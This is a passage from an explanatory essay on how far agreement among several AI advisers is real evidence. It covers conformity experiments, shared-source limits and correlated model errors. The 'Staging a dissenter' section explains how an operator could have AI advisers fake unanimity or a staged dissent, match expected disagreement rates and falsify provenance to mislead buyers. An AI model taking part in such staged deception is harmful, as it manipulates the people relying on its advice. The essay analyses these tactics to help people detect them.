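People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on income was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on recidivism, and five advisers did not significantly beat one on any task. If five advisers were fully independent and each was 70% accurate, their majority would be right 84% of the time. But the study's advisers were not fully independent, since they all learned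 from the same 500 profiles, and people didn't always follow the majority.

How the advisers split mattered much more than how many there were. The table shows how often people who initially disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer.

| Task | Three advisers, unanimous | Three advisers, 2–1 | Five advisers, unanimous | Five advisers, 4–1 | Five advisers, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
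| Income | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Recidivism | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Tsuchiya and Baba describe the reaction to unanimity as overreliance. When all three advisers were wrong, participants who had started with the right answer gave it up 79% of the time on income, 58% on recidivism and 68% on dating. When only two of the three were wrong, the figures were 40%, 25% and 35%. These averages are rough because results varied widely between participants.

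People had good reason to follow unanimous panels, however, because those panels were right more often than they were. The trees had learned from different selections of data and could disagree, so their agreement was informative. The experiment therefore measures how people react to unanimity, not whether they notice copies. If the researchers had shown one tree under five names, the panel would have been unanimous on every profile and still right only 70% of the time.

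A single dissenter among five advisers significantly reduced switching on recidivism and dating but not on income. It did not clearly improve people's judgments. They were not significantly more likely to keep a correct answer when the majority was wrong, and on recidivism they switched less often when the majority was right (35% of the time, down from 68%). The researchers also didn't assign dissent at random. It arose on profiles where the trees disagreed, and those profiles probably differed in other ways, such as how hard they were to judge.

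When five advisers split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it, and their confidence fell on the income and recidivism tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. But if independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a three-to-two majority is also right only 70% of the time, so it was reasonable to give it little weight.

In a second study, 88 new participants saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. Accuracy and switching did not differ significantly from those with the plain panel. The distinct brands and styles of the buyer's five advisers may therefore add little influence, although they help hide the fact that one operator runs them all.

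### Evidence or pressure

Tsuchiya and Baba present their results as a counterexample to Song and colleagues, because their own participants seemed to treat agreement as evidence. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", and another described the panel as a majority vote. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated pressure between 1.1 and 1.6 on average, and the ratings did not rise consistently with panel size.

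Their statistical evidence is weaker. They compared how much people switched with those people's ratings of the AI. In two of nine groups, people who thought the AI more intelligent than themselves switched more, and in one of nine, people who felt more pressure switched more. About one of these 18 tests would reach significance by chance. The intelligence ratings also don't show whether people thought five advisers knew more than one. The large effect of unanimity and the low ratings for pressure are better evidence, although some people may not notice pressure or want to admit it.

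The two studies could have found different results because they asked different kinds of questions. A prediction about income is right or wrong, so agreement among advisers who reach it separately is a reason to believe it. Whether to allow self-driving cars depends partly on a person's values, so agreement among agents may be better evidence of what a group approves of than of what is true. But the topics don't divide neatly into questions of fact and questions of value. Whether violent games make young people violent is partly a factual question, and it was the only topic on which the number of agents changed opinions.

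The studies differed in other ways. Song's agents chatted with participants and supported one another, while Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers gave separate written predictions and never spoke to each other. Most of Song's participants came from Western countries. Nobody has yet compared factual and opinion questions with the same advisers in the same setting.

An experiment on moral dilemmas suggests that an AI can influence people more when it gives reasons, even where there is no agreed answer. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of choices, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some joined a video call with six people, all working for the researchers, and heard four of the six give the same unpopular answer before their own turn. Others heard one supposed AI give that answer, either without reasons or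 with a sentence or two of justification. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the video call, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that did not.

One AI that gave reasons therefore had nearly as much influence as a unanimous group of people. Majority pressure can't explain that, since there was only one AI. But the index is hard to interpret. It measures distance from answers based on a control group that heard no outside opinions, and Venerina and colleagues treat a smaller distance as more conformity, though one would expect a larger distance to mean more conformity.

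The buyer's question is closer to a prediction about income than to a debate about video games, because the heat pump will either save her money or not. She also consults the five brands separately, so they can't pressure her as a group. If they mislead her, it is probably because she takes their agreement as evidence.

### Staging a dissenter

An operator can also use these findings. In the earlier calculation, the buyer's confidence was 0.927 after four yeses and one no, compared with 0.711 after five yeses, but only because she suspected an operator who makes every brand say yes. If her 10% suspicion is instead of an operator who always has one brand say no, her confidence after four yeses and one no is 0.772. If she thinks a dishonest operator is equally likely to use either script, her confidence is 0.794 after five yeses and 0.832 after four yeses and one no. A wary buyer therefore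 trusts a panel more when she can't predict the operator's script than when she expects unanimous answers.

A dissenter would probably reduce the operator's sales to trusting customers. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants followed unanimous panels more often than panels with one dissenter, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance on income, where they relied on the advisers most. AI advisers can adapt to each customer, so an operator could have them all agree by default and add a dissenter only for customers who ask who runs the advisers.

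The dissenter doesn't have to argue well. It could object to something minor, such as the colour of the casing, or start out sceptical and let the other advisers convince it. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) studies a similar setup, in which an AI agent listens alongside the user and the persuader tries to win it over. It also cites earlier work in which several virtual agents persuaded people better than one, especially when users saw one agent persuade another.

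Even well-meant design advice could help a dishonest operator. Song and colleagues suggest letting a few agents side with the user, in uses such as health campaigns, so that she doesn't feel outnumbered. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views to make people think again. They also warn that copied AIs could create an "artificial majority", but an operator could fake a minority just as easily.

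Staged dissent may be detectable over many questions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often honest panels should disagree. Condorcet's theorem says that if independent advisers are each right more than half the time, their majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Sasahara and colleagues add that the panel also looks divided more often. For K independent advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the probability of at least two votes on each side is

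1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

When 20 independent advisers with 90% accuracy answer a two-option question, at least two dissent from the majority about 61% of the time, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. With five advisers at 70% accuracy, at least two dissent 44% of the time, exactly one dissents 39% of the time, and all five agree only 17% of the time.

Sasahara and colleagues say a panel that disagrees less than this has a "dissent deficit". If a deficit remains after they allow for easy questions and differences in accuracy, they treat it as evidence that the advisers are not independent. A panel with exactly one dissenter on every question would look suspicious too. Five independent advisers, each 70% accurate, would produce that pattern on ten questions in a row less than once in 10,000 tries.

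A regulator could ask the five brands hundreds of questions, but the buyer is choosing only one heat pump. An operator who knows the formula could also make its brands disagree at the expected rates, especially on questions where it has nothing to sell.

### An experiment on disclosed common sources

No published experiment appears to have told people that several AI advisers share a model or an operator. In the closest studies, people see multiple answers from what they know is a single model. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), one interface displayed ten answers to the same prompt. Some participants took consistent answers as a sign of accuracy, and one said that having ten gave "a little bit more confirmation".

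In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT's help. After they had a chance to prompt it themselves, their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for higher confidence was seeing ChatGPT repeat its answer. They kept their original answer in 44 of the 47 cases, so most of the increases were in confidence about an answer they already held.

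These participants had a point. A model that is guessing may answer differently each time, so a consistent answer is some evidence that it isn't guessing. But a model that learned a mistake in training could repeat it in all ten answers.

A direct test would use factual questions and pay people for accuracy. Everyone would see five closely matched recommendations, but different groups would learn different things about the source:

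- nothing at all;
- that five companies run the advisers on five different models;
- that five companies run them on the same model;
- that one company runs all five;
- that one company runs all five, dictates their answers and earns a commission on each sale.

To avoid lying to anyone, the researchers could build each kind of panel and use questions on which the panels give the same advice.

The main result would be how many advisers people act as if they had heard. Participants would state the probability P that the recommendation is right, which the researchers would convert to log odds, L = ln(P / (1 − P)). The implied number of advisers is then

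n = (L₅ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

where L₀ is the value before any advice, L₅ the value after all five recommendations, and L₁ the value after one recommendation from an adviser that participants know to be independent. Someone who goes from 50% to 65% after one adviser, and from 50% to 80% after five, is treating the five as about 2.2 independent advisers. The right answer is five if the advisers are independent, one if they are honest copies, and zero if an operator dictates what they say. For separate companies that use the same model, it would depend on how often their advisers make the same mistakes.

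Using a ratio also separates double counting from general distrust of AI. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, models a worker whose own evidence overlaps with an AI's, and shows that distrust can partly offset counting the shared evidence twice. In ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with AI help, Bennouna estimates that people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Someone who discounts every adviser that heavily might seem to have allowed for copying. The ratio would still show that she counts five copies as five separate advisers, because her distrust shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same proportion.

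The experiment could settle two other questions if the researchers assigned dissenters at random, included some opinion topics, and had participants rate pressure separately from whether agreement made the advice more believable. Each group would need at least 64 people, more than in the earlier studies, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The group that knows the answers are dictated would matter most to the buyer. If its n were well above zero, telling her who runs the five brands would not be enough to protect her.

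## An experiment that multiplied AI reports from one document

Five honest copies of one adviser are worth only one adviser, but many panels of five are worth more than that and less than five independent advisers. If the heat-pump buyer's five advisers all read the manufacturer's test sheet, one may notice a footnote that the others miss, and each may make its own arithmetic mistakes. Bara's preprint is about the combined value of such reports. He defines a report that adds nothing, proves that no rule can always recognise one from the reports alone, and derives a limit on what repeated readings of one document can add. He then tests the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a language model.

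### A report that adds nothing

A copy adds no information to the reports already in hand. To write this in symbols, let Θ (theta) be the fact the buyer wants to know, R the reports she already has, and Z the new report. Z is a copy, or in Bara's phrase an "epistemic Sybil extension", when

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The letter I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given". A yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. A report that is right 70% of the time removes 0.119 bits of it on average. A second report with the same accuracy removes another 0.100 bits on average if it is independent of the first, but none if it is a copy.

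Whether a report is a copy depends on what its reader already has. A sixth adviser who only repeats the test sheet adds nothing for a buyer who has read it, but could inform one who hasn't. The adviser's motives make no difference. An epistemic Sybil multiplies apparent support, rather than identities as in Douceur's Sybil attack, and honest advisers can do that by retelling what they read.

However many reports an operator generates from one document, together they can't contain more information about the heat pump than the document does. If E is the document and Y is any collection of reports that derive only from it, then

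I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. Later reports can still add information, because the first may have skipped half of the test sheet.

AI advisers do not always base their reports only on the document. An adviser may have learned about heat pumps in training, and if it uses that knowledge to correct a mistake on the sheet, its report contains information the sheet lacks. Bara therefore counts a model's training as a possible source of evidence, and he tested with invented companies so that training could not help.

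### Why reports alone cannot reveal copying

The proof needs only two reports. Suppose two advisers of 70% accuracy both recommend the heat pump, and the buyer starts from even odds. If one is a copy of the other, the probability that the heat pump is good stays at 0.700. If they are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845

The buyer sees the same two yeses in both cases, so any fixed rule that uses only the reports and the advisers' accuracy must give the same probability, q, in both. The correct answers are about 0.145 apart, so q must be off by at least half that, about 0.072, in one of the cases. The best compromise is 0.772, which is 0.072 too high for copies and 0.072 too low for independent advisers. Choosing q at random doesn't help, because its average distances from the two correct answers still add up to at least 0.145.

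For any accuracy p above one half, Bara gives the unavoidable error as

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²])

With two reports, this error is modest, never exceeding about 0.075, but it grows with the size of the panel. For five yeses, the correct answers are 0.700 and 0.986, so any single answer is wrong by at least 0.143 in one of the two cases.

A rule can do better on average if it includes a prior probability of copying, such as the buyer's 10%. Two yeses then give 0.822, which is right on average over many panels if a tenth of them consist of copies. That figure is still too high for every panel of copies and slightly too low for every independent panel. The 10% also has to come from somewhere other than the two reports.

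The proof concerns a single question, but copying can leave evidence across many. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, point out that shared false answers are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones, as teachers know from marking multiple-choice tests. In their example, five databases list where five researchers work. One database is right about everyone, but two others copy from a database that is mostly wrong. A simple majority vote then gets three of the five researchers wrong, but the shared mistakes reveal the copying.

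This method requires a record of many answers and a way to tell which are false. It also works less well for yes-or-no questions, where two advisers who are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. The buyer has only one question, and she won't know the true answer until she has paid heating bills for a few winters.

### What many readings of one document are worth

Advisers who read the same document separately usually give slightly different reports. To calculate what their reports are worth, Bara uses a question with a numerical answer. For the buyer, this could be the heat pump's true yearly running cost, Θ. The test sheet implies a cost E, which differs from Θ by an error with variance σ² (the average squared error). Each adviser reports a cost that differs from E by a reading error with variance ν². We assume for now that the reading errors are independent of one another.

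Suppose the buyer averages m reports. The reading errors partly cancel, which reduces their variance to ν²/m. But every report contains the sheet's own error, so that part never cancels, and the variance of her average is

σ² + ν²/m

As m grows, this approaches σ² and gets no lower. With enough advisers the buyer learns exactly what the sheet implies, including its mistakes.

If each adviser read a different sheet instead, the average of n reports would have a variance of (σ² + ν²)/n, which keeps falling towards zero. The effective number of advisers is the n that makes the two variances equal:

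(σ² + ν²)/n = σ² + ν²/m

Solving for n gives

n = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)], where ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

ρ (rho) is the share of a report's error variance that comes from the sheet. It is also the correlation between any two advisers' errors. If ρ is zero, all m advisers count in full, and if it is one, together they count as one adviser. For values in between, n cannot exceed 1/ρ. When half of the error variance comes from the sheet, a million advisers count as slightly less than two.

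Advisers may also misread the sheet in the same way, especially if they run on the same model. If their reading errors have correlation γ (gamma), a share γ of the reading variance doesn't cancel either. The formula for n stays the same, but ρ rises to (σ² + γν²)/(σ² + ν²).

Survey statisticians have long used the same discount formula, and Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit its use for dependent experts to a 1985 paper by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also arrives at the limit of 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses an effective number to describe panels of AI judges. *Split the Labor* (2026) applies the discount to sources with a shared origin but adds, "We claim no exactness for this correction". Bara shows that the discount is exact if the errors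 are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated.

For yes-or-no answers, the formula slightly overstates the value of agreeing reports. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for a model in which several reports pass on one source's answer, each with some chance of getting it wrong. If the reports are 70% accurate and the correlation between them is 0.3, a second agreeing report is worth 0.516 of an independent one and a third is worth 0.158. Three agreeing reports are therefore worth about 1.67 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.875.

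### Thirty-two readings of the same memo

To test the theory, Bara generated short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave the revenue of one part of the business directly, a second part as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth on the previous quarter. A small language model in the same class as Anthropic's Haiku had to work out the total, which the memo never stated. True revenues varied around 500 with a standard deviation of 100. The total implied by each memo differed from the true revenue by an error with a standard deviation of 50, so even a perfect reader could not recover the true revenue from one memo.

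Bara also asked the model to guess revenues from the company names alone. Its errors were about five times as large as those from always answering with the average, which suggests it had no useful knowledge of the companies from training.

Using 100 companies that he kept out of the main tests, he estimated σ² at 2,518.7 and ν² at 5,107.8, which makes ρ about 0.330. He estimated γ, the correlation between reading errors, at 0.719. With these values, the formula gives the following effective numbers.

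| Reports on one memo | Effective number if reading errors are independent | Effective number with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2.15 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 1.21 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 3.03 | 1.23 |

If the same values held for the buyer's advisers, five yeses based on one test sheet would raise her probability from 0.700 after the first yes to only about 0.73.

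The main tests compared two ways of pooling reports. Naive pooling treats all reports as independent, while provenance-aware pooling accounts for which memo each report came from. Both start from the general expectation that revenues are around 500 and produce an estimate with a 95% interval. Coverage is how often the interval contains the true revenue, and it should be 95%.

For 300 new companies, naive pooling had a coverage of 0.940 with one report and 0.263 with 32 reports on the same memo. Bara's scores imply that the interval narrowed from about ±129 to ±30, even though the typical error of the estimate grew from about 63 to 84. The estimate got worse because naive pooling gave the additional reports so much weight that the general expectation, which had been correcting some of the model's mistakes, hardly counted. Provenance-aware pooling kept its coverage between 0.850 and 0.940.

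Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos about each company. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for naive pooling and 0.860 for provenance-aware pooling. With 16 memos, each containing its own error, coverage was 0.927 for both methods. Naive pooling implied a typical error of about 21 in both cases, because that figure depends only on the number of reports. The actual error was about 83 with one memo and 23 with 16.

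The same model read all 16 memos, so using one model did little harm when the evidence was separate. But the task required only arithmetic with invented figures. Shared training could matter more on questions where a model has learned something false, as it may have about heat pumps.

Provenance-aware pooling still fell short of 95% coverage with many reports, mainly because the model repeated its mistakes from one reading to the next. If its reading errors had been independent, averaging 32 readings should have reduced the variance of the total error from 7,627 to 2,678. The measured variance fell only from 9,177 to 7,510. The estimates of ν² and γ also show that most of the error was common to all readings of a memo. A reading was typically about 71 away from the total that the memo implied, but readings of the same memo had a standard deviation of only about 38.

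When Bara included the correlation of 0.719 in the calculation, coverage stayed between 0.940 and 0.953 for every number of reports. He decided to test this correction only after the simpler version had failed, so it needs an independent check. He did estimate the correlation on the separate 100 companies, though, and the main data gave a similar value of 0.703.

These results come from a single-author preprint, one small model and one kind of synthetic memo, so the 0.719 figure may not apply to other advisers. The model was also bad at arithmetic. When it missed a standard Bara had set in a pilot, he traced the failure to its calculations rather than to unclear memos. Large errors were more common than the formula assumes, with 1.2% of readings more than three standard deviations out, compared with 0.27% in a normal distribution.

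A stronger model would make fewer reading errors, which would improve the first report but wouldn't make the extra ones more valuable. If ν² fell to zero, every report would give exactly the total that the memo implied, ρ would be one, and the buyer would learn no more from 32 reports than from a single report.

### Text similarity as a test for copies

A buyer who cannot trace her advisers' sources might try comparing their texts. Bara tested a filter that converts each report's explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, groups explanations with similar numbers, and counts each group as one source.

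He created four sets of four reports for each of 200 companies. The reports in a set came from either one memo or four, and their explanations were either similar or dissimilar. To change the wording without changing the estimates, he replaced the model's own explanations with stock text. Switching from similar to dissimilar text raised the filter's average count of sources by 1.425. Switching from one memo to four raised it by only 0.040, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

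Bara chose a similarity threshold to balance the filter's two kinds of error. At that threshold, the filter merged 62% of pairs from different memos when their explanations were similar, which discards real evidence. It also separated 85% of pairs from the same memo when their explanations were dissimilar, which counts one source twice. No threshold brought both error rates below 84%.

The design made this failure almost inevitable, because the stock text didn't depend on the memo and so contained no clue to its source. Bara calls it a deliberately artificial stress test. An operator who controls the wording could make such a filter fail in the same way, but the test doesn't show how often the filter would fail on ordinary explanations.

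Better evidence comes from real news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used a detector that looks for shared runs of five words. In a sample of 200,000 articles, it linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet, and most of the links they checked reflected news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. In a separate test, the detector recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles after a language model had rewritten them, whichever of three models was used.

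Other comparisons did better on rewritten articles. Metales and colleagues measured how many of the people, places and organisations named in a report were missing from an earlier one, since a reporter working independently usually finds some new ones. This measure separated the AI rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, but it detected only 17% of naturally occurring articles that derived from the same source. The best ordinary similarity measures did about as well on the AI rewrites.

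A copier can also disguise the copies by adding invented details. In another test, the detectors reduced each group of apparent copies to one report, and an AI judge, phi4, then decided whether to believe false claims. It accepted 14% of the claims when the copies were plain rewrites and 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. Similarity is therefore a useful clue mainly when nobody is trying to hide the copying, and rules that weight advisers by similarity have the same weakness.

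### Why known provenance does not prove independence

Suppose the buyer obtains an accurate record of what each adviser read. If it shows that one adviser worked only from another's report and added nothing, she can ignore that adviser as a copy. If it shows only that two advisers read the same test sheet, she knows that their reports may overlap but not by how much. In Bara's results, for example, provenance-aware pooling had the source of every report but was still overconfident until he added the correlation between reading errors.

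Counting each document only once can discard evidence. Shao and colleagues compared two simple rules for yes-or-no reports with 65% accuracy: one keeps only the earliest report from each source, and the other counts every report in full. Counting every report gave smaller errors than keeping only the earliest when the correlation between reports from the same source was 0 or 0.3, but larger errors when it was 0.6 or 1.

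Medical reviewers face this problem when one clinical trial leads to several publications. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), the Cochrane Handbook, a guide for these reviewers, recommends linking the publications and keeping the useful information from each.

The buyer could give the record to an AI assistant, but the assistant might not use it properly. Metales and colleagues gave phi4 false claims about invented people, and it accepted 21% of them after one report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. A note explaining that all three came from one wire story lowered acceptance to 82%, which was not a significant change. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted none of the claims after the same note.

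Some newer models can correct for correlation between reports if they have all the figures. Shao and colleagues told models exactly how the reports were generated, including the correlation, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct probabilities without further help. When the reports were in fact independent, both models followed an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source, which made them less accurate. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three completely redundant reports about 2.9 times the weight of one. With real advisers the correlation is not given, so even the stronger models would first have to estimate it.

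Separate documents don't guarantee independence either. Two laboratories might test the same heat pump, which the manufacturer picked because it performed unusually well, or both might test at a temperature milder than the buyer's winters. Bara's examples are datasets that sample the same population and sensors that share noise from their surroundings. A provenance record omits connections that nobody recorded, and it may omit what the advisers learned in training, which could lead two advisers with no document in common to repeat the same mistake.

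An operator might falsify the record. If people give more weight to separate sources, the operator gains by hiding a shared one. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs could one day show, without revealing the sources, that two reports have no recorded source in common, but he leaves open how to make people declare their sources truthfully.

Even an honest and complete record can lead back to documents that one party created. The manufacturer could commission 16 test sheets under different letterheads, and the record would correctly list 16 documents. The buyer would then need to know who was behind the test sheets as well as who ran the advisers. Bara accepts that evidence roots can themselves be Sybils unless something, such as authentication or cost, limits who can create them.

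## Different advisers running on the same or similar models

The buyer's five advisers may also share the model that reads the documents and writes the advice, and even a complete record of owners and documents wouldn't show this. An honest small company that wants to sell heat-pump advice won't train its own model, because renting one is far cheaper. It pays for access, writes some instructions, picks a name and opens a website. If four competitors rent the same model, the result is what Reid and colleagues call a model monoculture.

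### How one model gets many names

Companies often rent the model through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which offers models from many developers through a single connection. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) used OpenRouter to reach all 15 models they tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* A third company can therefore stand between the one that offers an adviser and the one that developed its model.

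Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) and release the result under a new name. One leaderboard at Hugging Face, a site where people share models, listed 2,041 models, including many fine-tuned versions of other people's models. Large companies do this too. NVIDIA built Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the Colombian panel included both.

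A product can present one model as several advisers just by giving it different instructions for each persona. Other products put one question to several models and show how many agree. Even if such a product discloses which models it uses, a display of "four out of five agree" still counts a model and its fine-tuned version as two opinions.

### How often models make the same mistake

Because two accurate models agree mostly on correct answers, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Their measure is

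agreement on errors = (questions where both give the same wrong answer) / (questions where both are wrong)

They applied it to two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The average pair there matched on 42.3% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 12.7% at random.

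Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each of several features adds to a pair of models' agreement on errors. The accuracy row below is the sum of their separate estimates for the two models.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| Sizes further apart by one standard deviation | −0.022 | no data |
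| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.136 |

On Helm, high accuracy raises the overlap in models' mistakes about six times as much as a shared developer does. So if a buyer picks the five most accurate models she can find, the mistakes they still make are more likely to be the same ones.

The comparison with random answers probably exaggerates the problem. People who write exams choose tempting wrong answers, and an accurate model fails mainly on hard questions, where those answers are most tempting or the answer key is wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and so attract better models. Tieman and Markou used a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly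 each question's wrong answers attract models in general. The average overlap was still above chance, but well below what the raw figures suggest.

Some of the overlap also comes from the multiple-choice format. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the answer options, and two OpenAI models still avoided the letter D, whichever answer it labelled. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined whether 24 models tend to get the same groups of questions right or wrong. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain letters, and it depended largely on one very small model. The buyer's question has no lettered options, so this part of the overlap wouldn't affect her.

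Models also share errors when they give numbers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.771 between their errors. By the effective-number formula, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5. But if error means the gap between a forecast and what happened, some correlation is unavoidable. Everyone who gives rain a 30% chance is wrong by the same amount when it rains, even if they reached that number independently.

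Kim and colleagues simulated how shared judgements could affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With models chosen at random for each firm, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case ranking them low was correct.

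### Asking one model five times

If five brands run on one model, a buyer who consults all five is in effect asking that model the same question five times. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much repeated answers help. They asked 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity, and collected about 350 answers per question from each model. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

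Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from two different models. Five brands on one model would therefore be equivalent to 1.08 independent advisers, and five brands on five models to 1.49. As with Bara's repeated readings of one memo, averaging removes only the scatter between answers. It leaves the error in the model's usual answer, which accounts for about 91% of the variance. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced the median error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had been independent and centred on the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

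Making the answers more varied hardly helped. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the team's error changed by about 1% at most. They also gave each of five models a different estimation method, such as setting upper and lower bounds. This reduced the error by 4.6%, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods they had tried. Five personas that reason differently might be slightly better than five that only write differently, but the evidence is weak.

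All these models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (weights), and they ran without extended reasoning. The correlation could be lower or higher for the models behind commercial advisers.

Ding's audit shows that a model's agreement with itself can be misleading. Fifty-three people on a graduate course asked OpenAI models hard science questions, repeating each question 50 times. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent. GPT-4.1 is now an old model and the audit covers only difficult questions, so the 48% figure shouldn't be taken as a general error rate for consistent answers. In every comparison, agreement was still some evidence that an answer was correct, but that evidence was weakest for the model that agreed with itself most.

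Ding also compared a few models from different developers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice as often as their letter preferences would predict. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar (10 out of 14). For Claude Opus 4.7, it was 6 out of 12, which could be due to chance.

When a product lets models discuss a question before reporting their agreement, the discussion can increase that agreement without making the answer much more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, twice. The spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the part of the error that the copies shared stayed the same. The team's estimate improved by less than 1%, and revising without seeing the others' answers helped at least as much. A software fault garbled the answers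 shown to some copies, but excluding their teams barely changed the results. If a product displays only the final answers, its users see near-unanimity that the discussion produced.

### A vote against the best single model

Manrique and colleagues put 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law to their 15 models. The models' most common answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but other models often outvoted it. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

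Majority voting helps someone who doesn't already know which model is best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, so the vote beat a randomly picked model by nearly ten percentage points on average. It also beat 11 of the 15 models individually. The vote is disappointing mainly because 15 models with the same average accuracy that made errors independently would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

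Some of the shared failures came from flaws in the exam questions, which can cause even unrelated models to fail together. Of the ten hardest questions, two concerned a government resolution that the models had not received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

In the estimation study, Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. But mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with the average for teams that each used only one of them. A buyer who knows which adviser is most accurate should therefore mostly listen to that one. If she doesn't know, using advisers on different models protects her against picking a bad one, though far less than she might expect from the number of advisers.

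### Does it matter who developed the model?

Studies disagree about whether related models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that a shared company or architecture makes two models' errors more alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no detectable difference between models from the same family, whose average errors had a correlation of 0.833, and models from different families, whose average errors had a correlation of 0.825. The correlation was slightly higher for models of the same generation (0.871) than for models of different generations (0.824).

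In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), researchers expected a model from the Gemma family to share fewer errors with a judge from the Qwen family than another Qwen model would. Instead, the Gemma judge and the larger Qwen judge made the most similar errors of any two different models. The best second opinion came from pairing a cautious model with a decisive one, although this finding rests on only six arrangements.

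Manrique and colleagues also report that models group by ability rather than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence about shared errors, because they grouped models by how often they chose the same option, right or wrong. Two models that each get 90% of the questions right must agree on at least 80% of them, so strong models would group together even if they shared no mistakes.

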